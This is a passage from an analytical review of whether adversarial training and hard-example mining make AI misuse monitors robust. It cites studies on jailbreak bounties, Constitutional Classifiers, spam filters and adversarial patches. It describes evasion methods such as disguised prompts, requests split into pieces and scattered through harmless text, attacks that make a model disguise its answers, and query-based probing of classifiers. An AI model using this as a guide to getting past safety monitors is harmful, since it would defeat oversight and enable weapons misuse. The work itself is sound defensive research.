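x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇L) ).

The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. The attack moves every pixel a small distance α in the direction that raises the loss, and Π brings the result back inside S if it falls outside. This search could miss a much worse change elsewhere. To check, the researchers started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it ended at nearly the same loss almost every time. They conjectured that a network able to withstand this search would withstand any attack that relies on gradients.

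They then ran new attacks on the trained networks, with full access to the weights. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 98.8% without an attack and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. A network with ordinary training fell to 6.4% under a much simpler attack. On CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs, the trained network's accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images but only 45.8% under attack. These networks were image classifiers, not monitors, but they are a clear case of a mining-like loop producing real resistance to new attacks.

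The loop worked only under certain conditions. When the attack used in training took just one large step, the network learned to resist that attack but had no defense against the stronger one. Small networks trained against the strong attack assigned every image to the same class. Resistance on the digits also dropped sharply once the changes were slightly larger than those used in training. Someone who favors repeated mining can conclude that training should use the strongest search available, a large enough classifier, and a generous S.

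### Searching for attacks in language

Text has no equivalent of the rule for images that each pixel may change by at most ε, because a small change can reverse the meaning of a sentence and a complete rewrite can preserve it. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines S as a set of disguises that leave the intent of a prompt unchanged. Its attack program keeps a collection of disguise strategies, adds new ones from public sources, combines and mutates those that work, and revises those that fail. With 200 strategies and up to three steps, it can try about 8 million sequences.

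The program trains a copy of the existing monitor Qwen3Guard. For each training prompt, it tries disguises until the copy misclassifies the disguised prompt or the attempts run out. The copy then trains on both the disguised prompt and the original, each with the original's label. The program does the same with harmless prompts so that the copy doesn't learn to flag prompts just for being disguised. This procedure approximates the min-max objective by using a limited search instead of finding the exact maximum.

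On fixed test sets, the resulting monitor had an average recall of 95.0% across nine benchmarks and allowed nearly all ordinary harmless prompts. Qi and colleagues also ran their attack program against models from two earlier projects, LSA and MAGIC, which had trained the language model itself against an evolving attacker. The attacks succeeded more than 92% of the time, so many rounds of training against one attacker had evidently not prepared those models for a better one.

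Two other projects from 2026 measured resistance to new attacks over successive rounds. In *RvB* (2026), an automated attacker and a guardrail, a separate safety filter, took turns to improve. The guardrail stopped none of the new attacks at first and 45% of them in the final round, still less than half. Later versions also did better on attacks from earlier rounds, so the guardrail was not simply exchanging old weaknesses for new ones. This fits the idea that attacks share structure.

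The gains leveled off sooner in *FORK* (2026), where the attacker had five attempts per task and could learn from earlier ones. Most of the guardrail's improvement came in the early rounds. Each time the guardrail improved, the attacker had a chance to respond:

| Guardrail version | Attack success before the attacker's response | After it |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 update | 35.9% | 37.5% |
| After 2 updates | 31.2% | 35.9% |
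| After 3 updates | 37.5% | 39.1% |

The guardrail did no better after the third update than after the first. With only 65 pairs of tasks, each of the attacker's gains is just one to three cases, so the small differences mean little. The tasks were also used for training, so the lack of progress is harder to attribute to a failure to generalize.

### Human attackers over twenty rounds

None of this shows whether mined examples are better than the same number of ordinary ones. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran the longest controlled test of that question in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Their classifier decided whether a passage implies a given sentence, a task unrelated to safety, and the whole experiment used ten passages.

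Three groups of paid workers each wrote 550 sentences in each of 20 rounds. The first group wrote without seeing a model. The second saw a fixed model's answers and earned a bonus for every sentence that fooled it. The third did the same with a model that trained on all the group's sentences after every round, as in a mining loop. Other workers checked the labels. For the final test, researchers wrote about 1,000 new sentences without trying to fool any model.

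During the first four rounds, ordinary sentences gave the best results. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's sentences made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. It also did significantly better than the one trained on the second group's sentences, so updating the model between rounds was useful in itself. Anyone who judges mining after one or two rounds may be doing so before this benefit appears.

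Wallace and colleagues attribute the gain to variety. As the model improved, the old tricks stopped earning bonuses, and the workers wrote longer and more complex sentences. The labels were also harder to guess from the sentence alone. A model that did not see the passage got 75.4% of them right in the ordinary set but 69.7% in the third group's. The mined sentences also helped a different, newer model, which reached 85.8% with them and 83.1% with ordinary ones, so they did more than exploit the quirks of one model.

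The workers wrote new attacks against each updated model, and the share of their sentences that fooled it fell over time, as we would expect if repeated mining makes a monitor robust. But the final score of 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people, comes from a fixed test that was not adversarial. Progress had begun to level off by then, even with about 700 training sentences per passage. On two test sets from other sources, the models did no better than before the experiment, much like the pedestrian detectors that improved only on familiar scenes. Redwood Research later used human attackers in a similar way on a classifier that flags injuries in fiction.

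### What the hard examples contribute

Modern safety classifiers often train on mined attacks without anyone measuring what the mining added. Stepanov and Smechov (2026) trained Opir, a family of small, separate monitors, this way. They had language models write 30 harmful prompts for each of 996 categories, then repeatedly rewrote the prompts to get past existing safety models. Three language models checked that the rewritten prompts were still harmful. Because the search targeted those existing models rather than Opir, the method works only if different monitors make similar errors.

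Stepanov and Smechov compared Opir with other monitors on 12 public test sets using macro F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The largest version averaged 0.8045, just behind Nemotron Safety Guard at 0.8061, although they claim the highest average in their conclusion. Opir's training data included parts of two collections that also supplied four of the test sets. On the other eight, Opir averaged about 0.76 and Nemotron about 0.79. Opir takes about a quarter as long as Nemotron per input, which is an advantage for a monitor that has to run constantly. The researchers did not train a version without the mined prompts or attack the finished monitors, so their results provide almost no evidence about whether mining made Opir robust.

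In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) isolated the effect of choosing hard prompts. They trained two Llama models to refuse harmful requests, rather than training a separate monitor. For each of 5,000 harmful prompts, they sampled 64 answers from each model and counted how many were harmful. They kept the prompts that sometimes produced harmful answers, about 2,400 per model, and paired each with one of that model's own safe answers.

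They then trained one copy of the model on the hardest half of these prompts and another on a random half. A prompt that appeared in both halves had the same answer in both, so the copies differed only in which prompts they saw. In a second version of the experiment, they mixed in an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like attacks. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter models on held-out prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection.

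| Training prompts | Attack success, 8B | Attack success, 3B | Harmless look-alikes refused, 8B | Harmless look-alikes refused, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 20.1% | 22.4% | 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 1.1% | 83.8% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 0.9% | 78.6% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half, with harmless prompts | 5.1% | 3.4% | 49.0% | 66.2% |
| Random half, with harmless prompts | 7.9% | 6.8% | 30.0% | 52.4% |

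Without harmless prompts, the hardest half and the random half both made the models refuse nearly everything that resembled an attack, and the choice of prompts hardly mattered. When harmless prompts were included, the hardest half left about a third fewer successful attacks than the random half on the larger model and half as many on the smaller one. The true benefit of hard prompts may be greater, since a random half already contains about half of the hardest prompts.

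But the models that trained on the hardest half also refused many more harmless look-alikes. Lowering a monitor's threshold has the same effect, so hard prompts may have made the models more cautious without making them better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Gupta and colleagues describe the choice as a tradeoff. They tested only on fixed sets of prompts and did not search for new attacks on the retrained models.

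Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, did both: they trained versions with and without mined examples and then attacked each one. They too trained the language model itself. Their method changes the model's activations so that harmful and harmless exchanges look clearly different inside it. It uses a triplet loss,

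max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m),

where d is a distance, a is the activation in question, p is one it should resemble, n is one it should differ from, and m is the margin by which it should be closer to p. For a harmful exchange, p is the average of the retrained model's harmful activations, and n is the activation that the original model produced for the same exchange.

For the version with mining, the researchers inserted a small attack network at a randomly chosen layer and trained it to make the model give harmful answers. They replaced the network every 30 steps as the model changed. The attack networks' outputs made up 30% of the harmful activations used in training. The paper calls these activations "hard negatives", although they are hard positives.

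Some of the new attacks added an optimized string of text to the prompt, which a user could do. The others changed the numbers that represent the input internally, which requires direct access to the model. Two automated judges, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, determined which attacks on Llama 3 8B had succeeded.

| Attack and judge | Requests | Successes without mining | Successes with mining |
|---|---|---|---|
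| Internal numbers, StrongREJECT | 41 | 5 | 2 |
| Internal numbers, HarmBench | 41 | 27 | 31 |
| Stronger text attack, StrongREJECT | 80 | 0 | 2 |
| Stronger text attack, HarmBench | 80 | 0 | 3 |

Simko and colleagues found that HarmBench sometimes counts an answer as harmful because of its opening words, even if the rest is nonsense. StrongREJECT is therefore probably the better guide for the attacks on internal numbers, and mining helped according to its scores. These attacks are also the most similar to the ones the attack network made during training. On the text attack, which is closer to what users can do, both judges counted slightly more successful attacks with mining, but the difference was only two or three cases out of 80 and could be chance. The paper's introduction reports that, compared with an earlier defense, attack success fell from 29% to 5% on internal numbers and from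 14% to 0% on text. The 5% comes from the version with mining and the 0% from the version without it.

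## The view that an adaptive opponent breaks the analogy

Many of the results in favor of repeated mining come from fixed tests or from attackers with only a few attempts. Critics of the analogy with face and pedestrian detection argue that a real opponent changes its attacks in response to every new version of the monitor, so mining never has a fixed set of examples to finish. They add that harmful exchanges are more varied and harder to collect than faces, and that the developer has to remove every weakness because an opponent needs only one.

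### Examples that react to the classifier

An opponent changes its behavior when a monitor improves, unlike wallpaper, which stays the same when a face detector improves. This undermines the proof that mining converges, because the proof compares different weights β and β′ on one training set D. Let D(β) be the examples that arrive once a monitor with weights β is in use. A developer can mine the old set D until no hard examples are left, release the monitor, and then face D(β), which the opponent has filled with whatever that monitor lets through. A monitor with weights β′ would face a different set, D(β′), so the lowest loss on D no longer identifies the best monitor.

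The argument that the loop must stop also fails. It assumes that the same set of examples never comes up twice, but an opponent can bring back an old set by returning to an old attack.

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) distinguish an adaptive opponent from ordinary drift. Learning methods for drifting data allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier. The paper's experiments with spam filters suggest that the difference is large. A filter trained on messages from a linguistics mailing list classified a different collection of email almost as well as a filter trained on that collection did. The same type of filter failed completely against a simulated spammer who knew how it worked.

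The spammer in this model gains ΔU from each message that gets through and pays W(x, x′) to change a message x into x′. For every message that the filter would flag, the spammer finds the cheapest change that gets it through and makes that change if

W(x, x′) < ΔU.

Otherwise the message stays as it is. Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that accounts for this behavior by estimating how likely each message is to be a disguised version of some other spam message.

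| Filter and spammer | Spam missed, out of 481 | Harmless messages flagged, out of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, spammer does not adapt | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, spammer adapts | 481 | 2 |
| Opponent-aware filter, spammer adapts | 93 | 0 |

The last row is encouraging for defenders, but that filter was given the spammer's exact options, costs and gains. With a different set of permitted changes, the opponent-aware filter missed 164 messages. The filter also depends on the spammer behaving as predicted. The predicted spammer always disguises a message that the ordinary filter would catch, if the cost of disguising it is low enough. The opponent-aware filter therefore gives the undisguised version zero probability of being spam, and would let it through if a spammer sent it.

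### Retraining in circles

A spammer could exploit this by returning to plain messages, and the developer would then need the old filter again. A small game with made-up numbers shows how this cycle can go on forever. The opponent chooses between two attack families, A and B, and the developer chooses what to train the monitor on. Each cell gives the share of attacks that get through, which the opponent wants to raise and the developer wants to lower.

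| | Opponent uses A | Opponent uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor trained on A | 10% | 80% |
| Monitor trained on B | 80% | 10% |
| Monitor trained on both | 25% | 25% |

Suppose the developer always retrains only on the most recent attack. When the monitor has trained on A, the opponent switches to B and gets 80% of attacks through. The developer retrains on B, which cuts the rate to 10%, and the opponent goes back to A. In each of the four cells in the first two rows, at least one side can gain by changing only its own choice, so none is a Nash equilibrium and the two sides keep switching. Choosing between these two monitors at random would still let 45% of attacks through.

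Dalvi and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran their spam game for many rounds. The filter's performance alternated between two values. The spammer added features that the filter counted as signs of a harmless message, so the retrained filter stopped counting them that way. The spammer then dropped those features, and after the next retraining the filter counted them as signs of a harmless message again. The opponent-aware filter did better than the ordinary one in every round, but it did not end the cycle.

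Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that cycling can happen even with a linear classifier, in a setting simpler than email. In their game, feature i has an average of μ_i among positives and −μ_i among negatives, and the opponent can shift each feature by up to ε. If ε is larger than |μ_i|, the opponent can push the two averages past each other.

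Suppose a feature has μ = 1 and the opponent has ε = 3. The classifier starts with a positive weight on the feature, since positives average 1 and negatives −1. The opponent shifts positives down to −2 and negatives up to 2, and retraining on these examples makes the weight negative. The opponent's best move is now to shift positives up to 4 and negatives down to −4, and retraining makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues show that with enough features of this kind, and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier never converges.

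The same game does have an equilibrium, in which the classifier ignores every feature that the opponent can shift this far and relies on the rest. A developer can reach it by finding the worst attack on each candidate classifier while choosing the weights, as the min-max objective requires, instead of responding to the last attack. The opponent in this game is stronger than a user of an AI system in one respect, because it can alter harmless examples as well as harmful ones.

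A supporter of mining can reply that a sensible developer keeps the old attacks in the training set. In the table, the monitor trained on both families lets 25% of attacks through whatever the opponent does. This is a good answer to the cycling problem if one monitor can learn all the known families without too many false alarms. The *RvB* guardrail got better at stopping attacks from earlier rounds as training went on, which suggests that this is often possible.

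The developer has to keep those attacks deliberately. The mining algorithm with a convergence guarantee can drop easy examples from its cache, because they remain in the training set and a later search will find them if they become hard again. But attacks that an opponent has abandoned disappear from live traffic. Recent results can also mislead the developer, because while the opponent is using B, the monitor trained on B alone looks better than the one trained on both.

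Keeping every old attack still offers no protection against a family C that nobody has seen. All three monitors in the table might let 80% of C through. The developer can then add C to the mined pool, and the opponent can look for D. Whether this cycle ends depends on how many families there are and how much the monitor learns about new families from old ones.

### When pedestrians try to hide

The most direct test of the analogy is pedestrian detection in which the pedestrians try to avoid being detected. According to *PBCAT* (2025), a paper on training detectors to resist such attempts, Thys and colleagues (2019) were the first to design printed patterns that fooled person detectors. Researchers later produced patterned outfits that can hide the wearer from state-of-the-art detectors.

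Defenses have had mixed success since then. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested several defenses on 540 photographed frames of a printed pattern. The pattern fooled an undefended detector, but its effect weakened with distance, and the detector's average precision rose from 60% up close to 85% at nine meters. Two defenses effectively removed the pattern. Another, which had worked well on digitally altered images, tended to mistake people for patterns and so caused new detection errors.

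Two months later, *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reported that one outfit defeated several defenses in the physical world. The researchers tried clothes after finding that the size of a printed patch affected how well defenses worked. In 2026, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* described printed patterns that made people effectively invisible to detectors, most strongly at 1 to 1.5 meters.

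These experiments are weak evidence about hard negative mining, because the detectors are modern neural networks and no experiment compares one trained with mining to one trained without it. But they strongly support the claim that how well a detector finds pedestrians who ignore it does not predict how well it finds pedestrians who want to evade it. They also show that a physical opponent works under constraints, since a pattern that hides someone at one meter may fail at nine.

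### The open-ended class changes sides

Mining suited Rowley and colleagues' work on face detection because it searched non-faces, the class that was hard to sample. For a monitor, harmless traffic is plentiful, and the harmful exchanges are hard to sample because they are rare and take whatever form the opponent chooses.

This reversal makes the useful errors much harder to find. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, reading the roughly 1,090 flagged ones turns up about 1,000 hard negatives. Finding a single hard positive means reading about 100,000 unflagged exchanges.

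A mining loop that runs on live traffic will therefore collect almost only hard negatives. It will reduce the monitor's false alarms, as mining did for face detectors, but it will not make evasion harder and may make it easier. Each hard negative trains the monitor to pass a harmless input it had wrongly flagged, and an opponent can look for attacks that resemble that input. Face detectors did not have this problem because nobody was disguising faces as background to evade them.

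Researchers who built detectors could also choose what counted as a positive. Sung and Poggio limited theirs to frontal faces and suggested building separate detectors for other poses. The developer of a misuse monitor has less freedom, since leaving disguised requests out of the definition would defeat the monitor's purpose.

The variety of harmful exchanges depends on what the opponent can change. A scam message has to persuade its reader to do something, and a request for help with a weapon has to produce usable instructions. Dalvi and colleagues assume that spammers won't alter a message so much that it no longer helps to sell the product. If harmful content has features that an opponent can't remove without defeating its purpose, these could play the role of the features that survive in Balcan and colleagues' equilibrium, and the class of positives would be large but limited.

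Evidence from text-message filters supports part of this reply. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a spam detector that caught 910 of 913 real scam messages from a separate collection published in 2024. Most of these messages were fairly similar in meaning to spam in the training data, but the detector also did well on the 61 that were not. Real scammers did not vary their content enough to escape the detector, though they were not reacting to it.

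Disguises were a much bigger problem than new content. One kind of manipulation cut the same detector's accuracy on a set of spam messages from 99.0% to 41.3%. It also cut the accuracy of three publicly available phone filtering apps from between 78% and 90% to between 40% and 43%. Salman and colleagues found that another manipulation, which also fooled filters in the laboratory, did not survive transmission as a text message. An opponent trying to evade a language model's monitor faces a similar limit, because a disguise that hides a request from the monitor may also cause the model to misinterpret the request or give a worse answer.

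### One gap among many

Suppose attacks fall into 50 families and mining has given the monitor a 95% chance of stopping each one. If these chances are independent, the monitor has about an 8% chance (0.95^50) of stopping all 50. The opponent then has about a 92% chance of having at least one family that works, even though the monitor looks strong against the average family.

The assumption that families of evasions are independent may be too pessimistic. If training a monitor on one family also helps it against others, few gaps might remain. Researchers have studied this kind of transfer most thoroughly with altered images, and the results are mixed.

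Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained image classifiers against one kind of image-altering attack at several strengths, then tested them on six other kinds. Their score compares a classifier's accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy that a reference network achieved by training against that same attack. A score of 100 means the two accuracies are equal.

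| Strength of alterations in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score on the trained kind | Average score on six unforeseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some resistance carried over, since training at strength 4 tripled the average score on unforeseen kinds. But a developer who looked only at the trained kind would have kept increasing the strength to 16, which would have made the classifier worse at resisting the others. Training against a different kind of alteration worked better, averaging up to 50.7 on the unforeseen kinds, but this was still only about half of what training on each of those kinds could achieve.

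Training a classifier to resist one kind of attack can also make it more vulnerable to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that a classifier in a simple statistical setting must give up some resistance to one kind of change to gain resistance to another. When they trained a network on handwritten digits against three kinds at once, its accuracy under attack was only about 50%. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) also found that resistance to one kind sometimes reduced resistance to others. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) found that training against one type of visual noise helped with many other alterations, while training against distortions based on JPEG compression did the most harm to overall robustness. Which hard negatives are mined,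 and in what order, may therefore matter as much as how many.

Salman and colleagues found a similar pattern in text messages, with more transfer than Kang and colleagues found. They retrained their detector on two kinds of manipulation and compared it with a version trained on all nine. On five unseen kinds from the same family as one of the two, it came within 2.3 percentage points of the fully trained version. On the manipulation that had cut accuracy to 41.3%, which belongs to a different family, it reached 79.7%, compared with 99.5% for the fully trained version. Training on other manipulations closed about two thirds of the gap but left one disguised message in five undetected. These manipulations were fixed, and an opponent who adapted to the retrained detector might have evaded it more often.

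Some detectors transfer to new attacks better than others. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), researchers trained a detector of altered images on two kinds of attack and tested it on four others. Its accuracy ranged from 93.5% to 97.5%, and it caught at least 98% of the altered images from each kind. Two of the four older detectors in the same test performed close to chance. This is good evidence that unforeseen attacks need not defeat a detector. However, the attacks targeted an image classifier, not the detector, so the detector did not face an opponent trying to evade it.

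An opponent's knowledge can matter as much as the kind of attack. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested a malware detector that its developers regularly update as malware changes. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector succeeded every time. An attacker who could only query the detector's scores, and had to produce malware that still worked, succeeded 13% of the time. The first attacker also had the advantage of altering the numbers that represent a program without having to produce a working one.

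Training against these attacks reduced their success rates to as low as 3.2% and 5.1%. But a detector trained against one of the two attackers gained no useful protection against the other. Regular updates for natural change had not protected the detector from the first attacker either, which fits the distinction Dalvi and colleagues drew between drift and an opponent.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 recent language model defenses using well-resourced attacks adapted to each one. Against most of the defenses, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

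Few real users have such resources or know a monitor's weights. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge of a classifier. But they also showed, using spam data, that an attacker can efficiently learn enough about a linear classifier to construct attacks. Keeping a monitor's weights secret therefore helps less if outsiders can send the monitor many queries and see the results.

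A limit on queries makes it harder for a user to find a gap among the 50 families. If exactly one family gets past the monitor and a user can try ten at random before losing access, the user has a 20% chance of finding it. The developer can therefore stop most such users without closing every gap. This protection weakens if users share what they learn, since 50 users who each try a different family are certain to find the gap, and the one who succeeds can tell the others. A model in training may get far more attempts than any user.

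## The view that mining raises the cost of evasion

People who hold the third view accept that every monitor has gaps and that some opponents will find them. But a user who gets only ten attempts may never find the one attack family that works. People who hold this view therefore judge a monitor by how long it takes to find a gap, how many kinds of harmful request then get through, and how quickly the developer closes the gap.

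These quantities determine whether evasion is worth the trouble. Suppose that finding a gap costs an opponent C and that n harmful requests get through before the developer closes it. Each answer would be worth v at full quality, but evasion often makes answers worse, so let q be the share of the value that remains. Evasion pays if

n · q · v > C,

much as the simulated spammer of Dalvi and colleagues disguised a message only when the gain exceeded the cost. If a search costs $5,000 and each answer would be worth $100 but loses half its value, the opponent needs more than 100 answers to break even. A developer who closes the gap after 60 has made the search a waste of money without having prevented it.

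The argument is weaker for an attacker who wants one very dangerous answer and would put almost any amount of effort into getting it. It is also weaker when somebody publishes a working attack, because others can copy it with almost no searching of their own.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on how much effort evasion takes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes misuse monitors that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are designed mainly to stop universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal one works on the great majority of harmful questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues reason that a person without expertise needs many detailed, correct answers to make such a weapon, so an attack that works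 on only one question is of limited use.

The training data start from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers for each category. Software then translates and paraphrases them, and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also writes new attacks based on descriptions of known attack methods. Sharma and colleagues add a large pool of harmless exchanges to reduce false positives.

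They trained two classifiers on these data: one that read the user's input, and one that scored the answer token by token so that it could stop the model partway through its answer.

This training method is only partly hard-example mining. The developer includes most examples to cover a rule, whether or not an earlier classifier got them wrong. The developer can therefore cover harmful topics that no user has yet asked about, and can add a topic by adding a rule. The automated attacks are closer to mining, but Sharma and colleagues do not report results for a classifier trained without them. They found that classifiers generally caught more attacks at a fixed false positive rate when trained on more data and more kinds of rewriting. Their results are therefore better evidence of how hard a well-trained monitor is to evade than of how much mining adds to that difficulty.

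### Thousands of hours of attacks

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated, and gave them ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is why the paper's stated figure is more than 3,000 hours. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The best participant, with all of their attacks combined, got answers to six questions in detail similar to the unguarded model's.

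But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, limited to chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to computing costs. It blocked 95% of a fixed set of new attacks, while the model's own safety training blocked 14%. The 3,000 hours and the 0.38-point increase come from different systems, and nobody had yet shown that one system could achieve both.

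A public demonstration in February 2025 came closer to testing that. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did over the next two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal.

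The result was one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours of work. This is disappointing to someone who expects mining to make a monitor robust, but on the third view it is a measure of the effort evasion takes. The total includes the time of everyone who failed, so it reflects how rare success was, and the successful team needed far less time.

Some features of the demonstration made evasion look easier than it would be in practice. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real evader might have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate people who triggered them repeatedly and fix the gaps those people found. Other features made evasion look harder. Real evaders have more than a week, and some have more to gain than the $20,000 prize for a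 universal jailbreak.

### Letting the classifier see the whole exchange

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in these classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that split a harmful request into pieces and scatter them through harmless material, and attacks that make the model disguise its answer, as in the "food flavorings" case.

Cunningham and colleagues' main repair was the classifier that reads the question and the answer together. They found that their ordinary input classifier already did this well without special training, so they let it read the answers too. This changed the classifier's input, not only its training data. A classifier that reads only answers cannot recognize a perfectly disguised one, however many hard positives it trains on, just as no choice of weights can separate a face from a non-face with identical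 features. The search for failures was still useful because it showed which information the monitor lacked.

Cunningham and colleagues then built a two-stage version that uses less compute, followed by the final system, which uses a probe as its first stage. Paid testers attacked all four systems. The table gives the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The last two columns give the share of live traffic that each system refused and the compute it used relative to the oldest system.

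| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability | Live traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | about 53,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | about 114,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

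The number of queries per vulnerability more than doubles from the first row to the second, but these are small counts. The first two systems had 15 vulnerabilities between them, and the second received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%. If both were equally hard to attack, we would expect about 3.7 of the 15 to fall on the second system. It had 2. The probability of 2 or fewer is

Σ (k = 0 to 2) C(15, k) · 0.245^k · 0.755^(15−k) ≈ 0.25,

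where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 15. So a gap this large in the new system's favor would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time even if the change had achieved nothing.

The same test gives a probability of about 0.15 for the final system against the oldest. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which gives a probability of about 0.045 against the oldest. This is some evidence of progress, but the conditions differed. Anthropic replaced half of the questions for the last two systems, raised the top reward and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. The test also treats each vulnerability as a separate event, although one skilled person may have found several.

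The discovery times are even harder to interpret. Testers found four attacks on the oldest system that answered all eight questions at half detail, and these took 27 hours to find on average, by the testers' own account. They found only one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and one case is too few to estimate the typical time. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took 33 hours to find on average, and the only one in the final system took 30. Discovery times therefore did not keep rising in the later systems, although not all of these attacks had to answer every question.

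A footnote in the paper matters more than any of these averages. No participant in the bounty program found a jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model, but expert testers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty therefore measures how hard evasion is for the kind of people who join bounties, and the difficulty may differ for a better-equipped opponent.

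Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. The system's refusal rate on live traffic was 0.05%, which Anthropic calls an 87% drop from the original classifiers, based on the 0.38% rate from 2025. The drop is only about a third from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design, and the two systems in between refused less.

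There is much stronger evidence that the monitoring system now needs less computing than that it has become more robust. The final system uses about one twenty-ninth as much computing as the oldest one, and according to Anthropic it adds only about 1% to the cost of running a model. On the third view, this is progress even if evasion is no harder than before, because the developer can use the saved computing for more testing or for monitors that cover other kinds of misuse.

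### What the evader gives up

An evader who gets past the monitor may get worse answers from the model. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by giving Claude Opus 4 a set of graduate-level science questions in the forms that two of the successful attacks require. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack therefore left about 15% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second left about half.

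This loss lowers q in the inequality, and the monitor is partly responsible for it, because without a monitor the evader would not need such contorted prompts. But evaders will choose the attack that reduces quality least. Cunningham and colleagues find the large difference in quality loss between the two attacks concerning, because it suggests that people can develop attacks that reduce quality even less. A more capable model may also answer disguised prompts better, and even its degraded answers may give an evader more information than they could find elsewhere.

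Errors also accumulate over a long process. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project of N steps in which the evader has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on their most successful tester. The chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is 0.6^N, or about 0.6% for ten steps. They stress that this is an illustration and that it assumes the steps are independent. The steps would not be independent with a universal jailbreak, because an attack that works at one step will probably work at the rest. An evader who can recognize a poor answer can also ask again. The calculation therefore applies best to an evader with little expertise and an unreliable attack.

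### Government testers and Claude Fable 5

Independent testers have also measured how long evasion takes. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests leading models, often in partnership with the companies that make them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but the effort required varied widely. For two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier one's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to get past the later one's.

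This is a roughly fortyfold increase, and the reason for it fits the third view well. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, the kind of shortcut that training on known attacks removes, whereas the expert had to invent something new to attack the later system. However, the comparison covers only two systems, and biological misuse is among the best-defended areas. The institute found that attacks for other purposes were often much easier to develop, even on the same model, and that some very recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack, and the strength of the safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into them.

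The institute argues that safeguards can delay a dangerous ability from becoming cheap and widely available, giving governments and companies time to prepare. This time is sometimes called an adaptation buffer. The institute does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, but by this argument, a monitor that opponents will eventually defeat can still be worth having.

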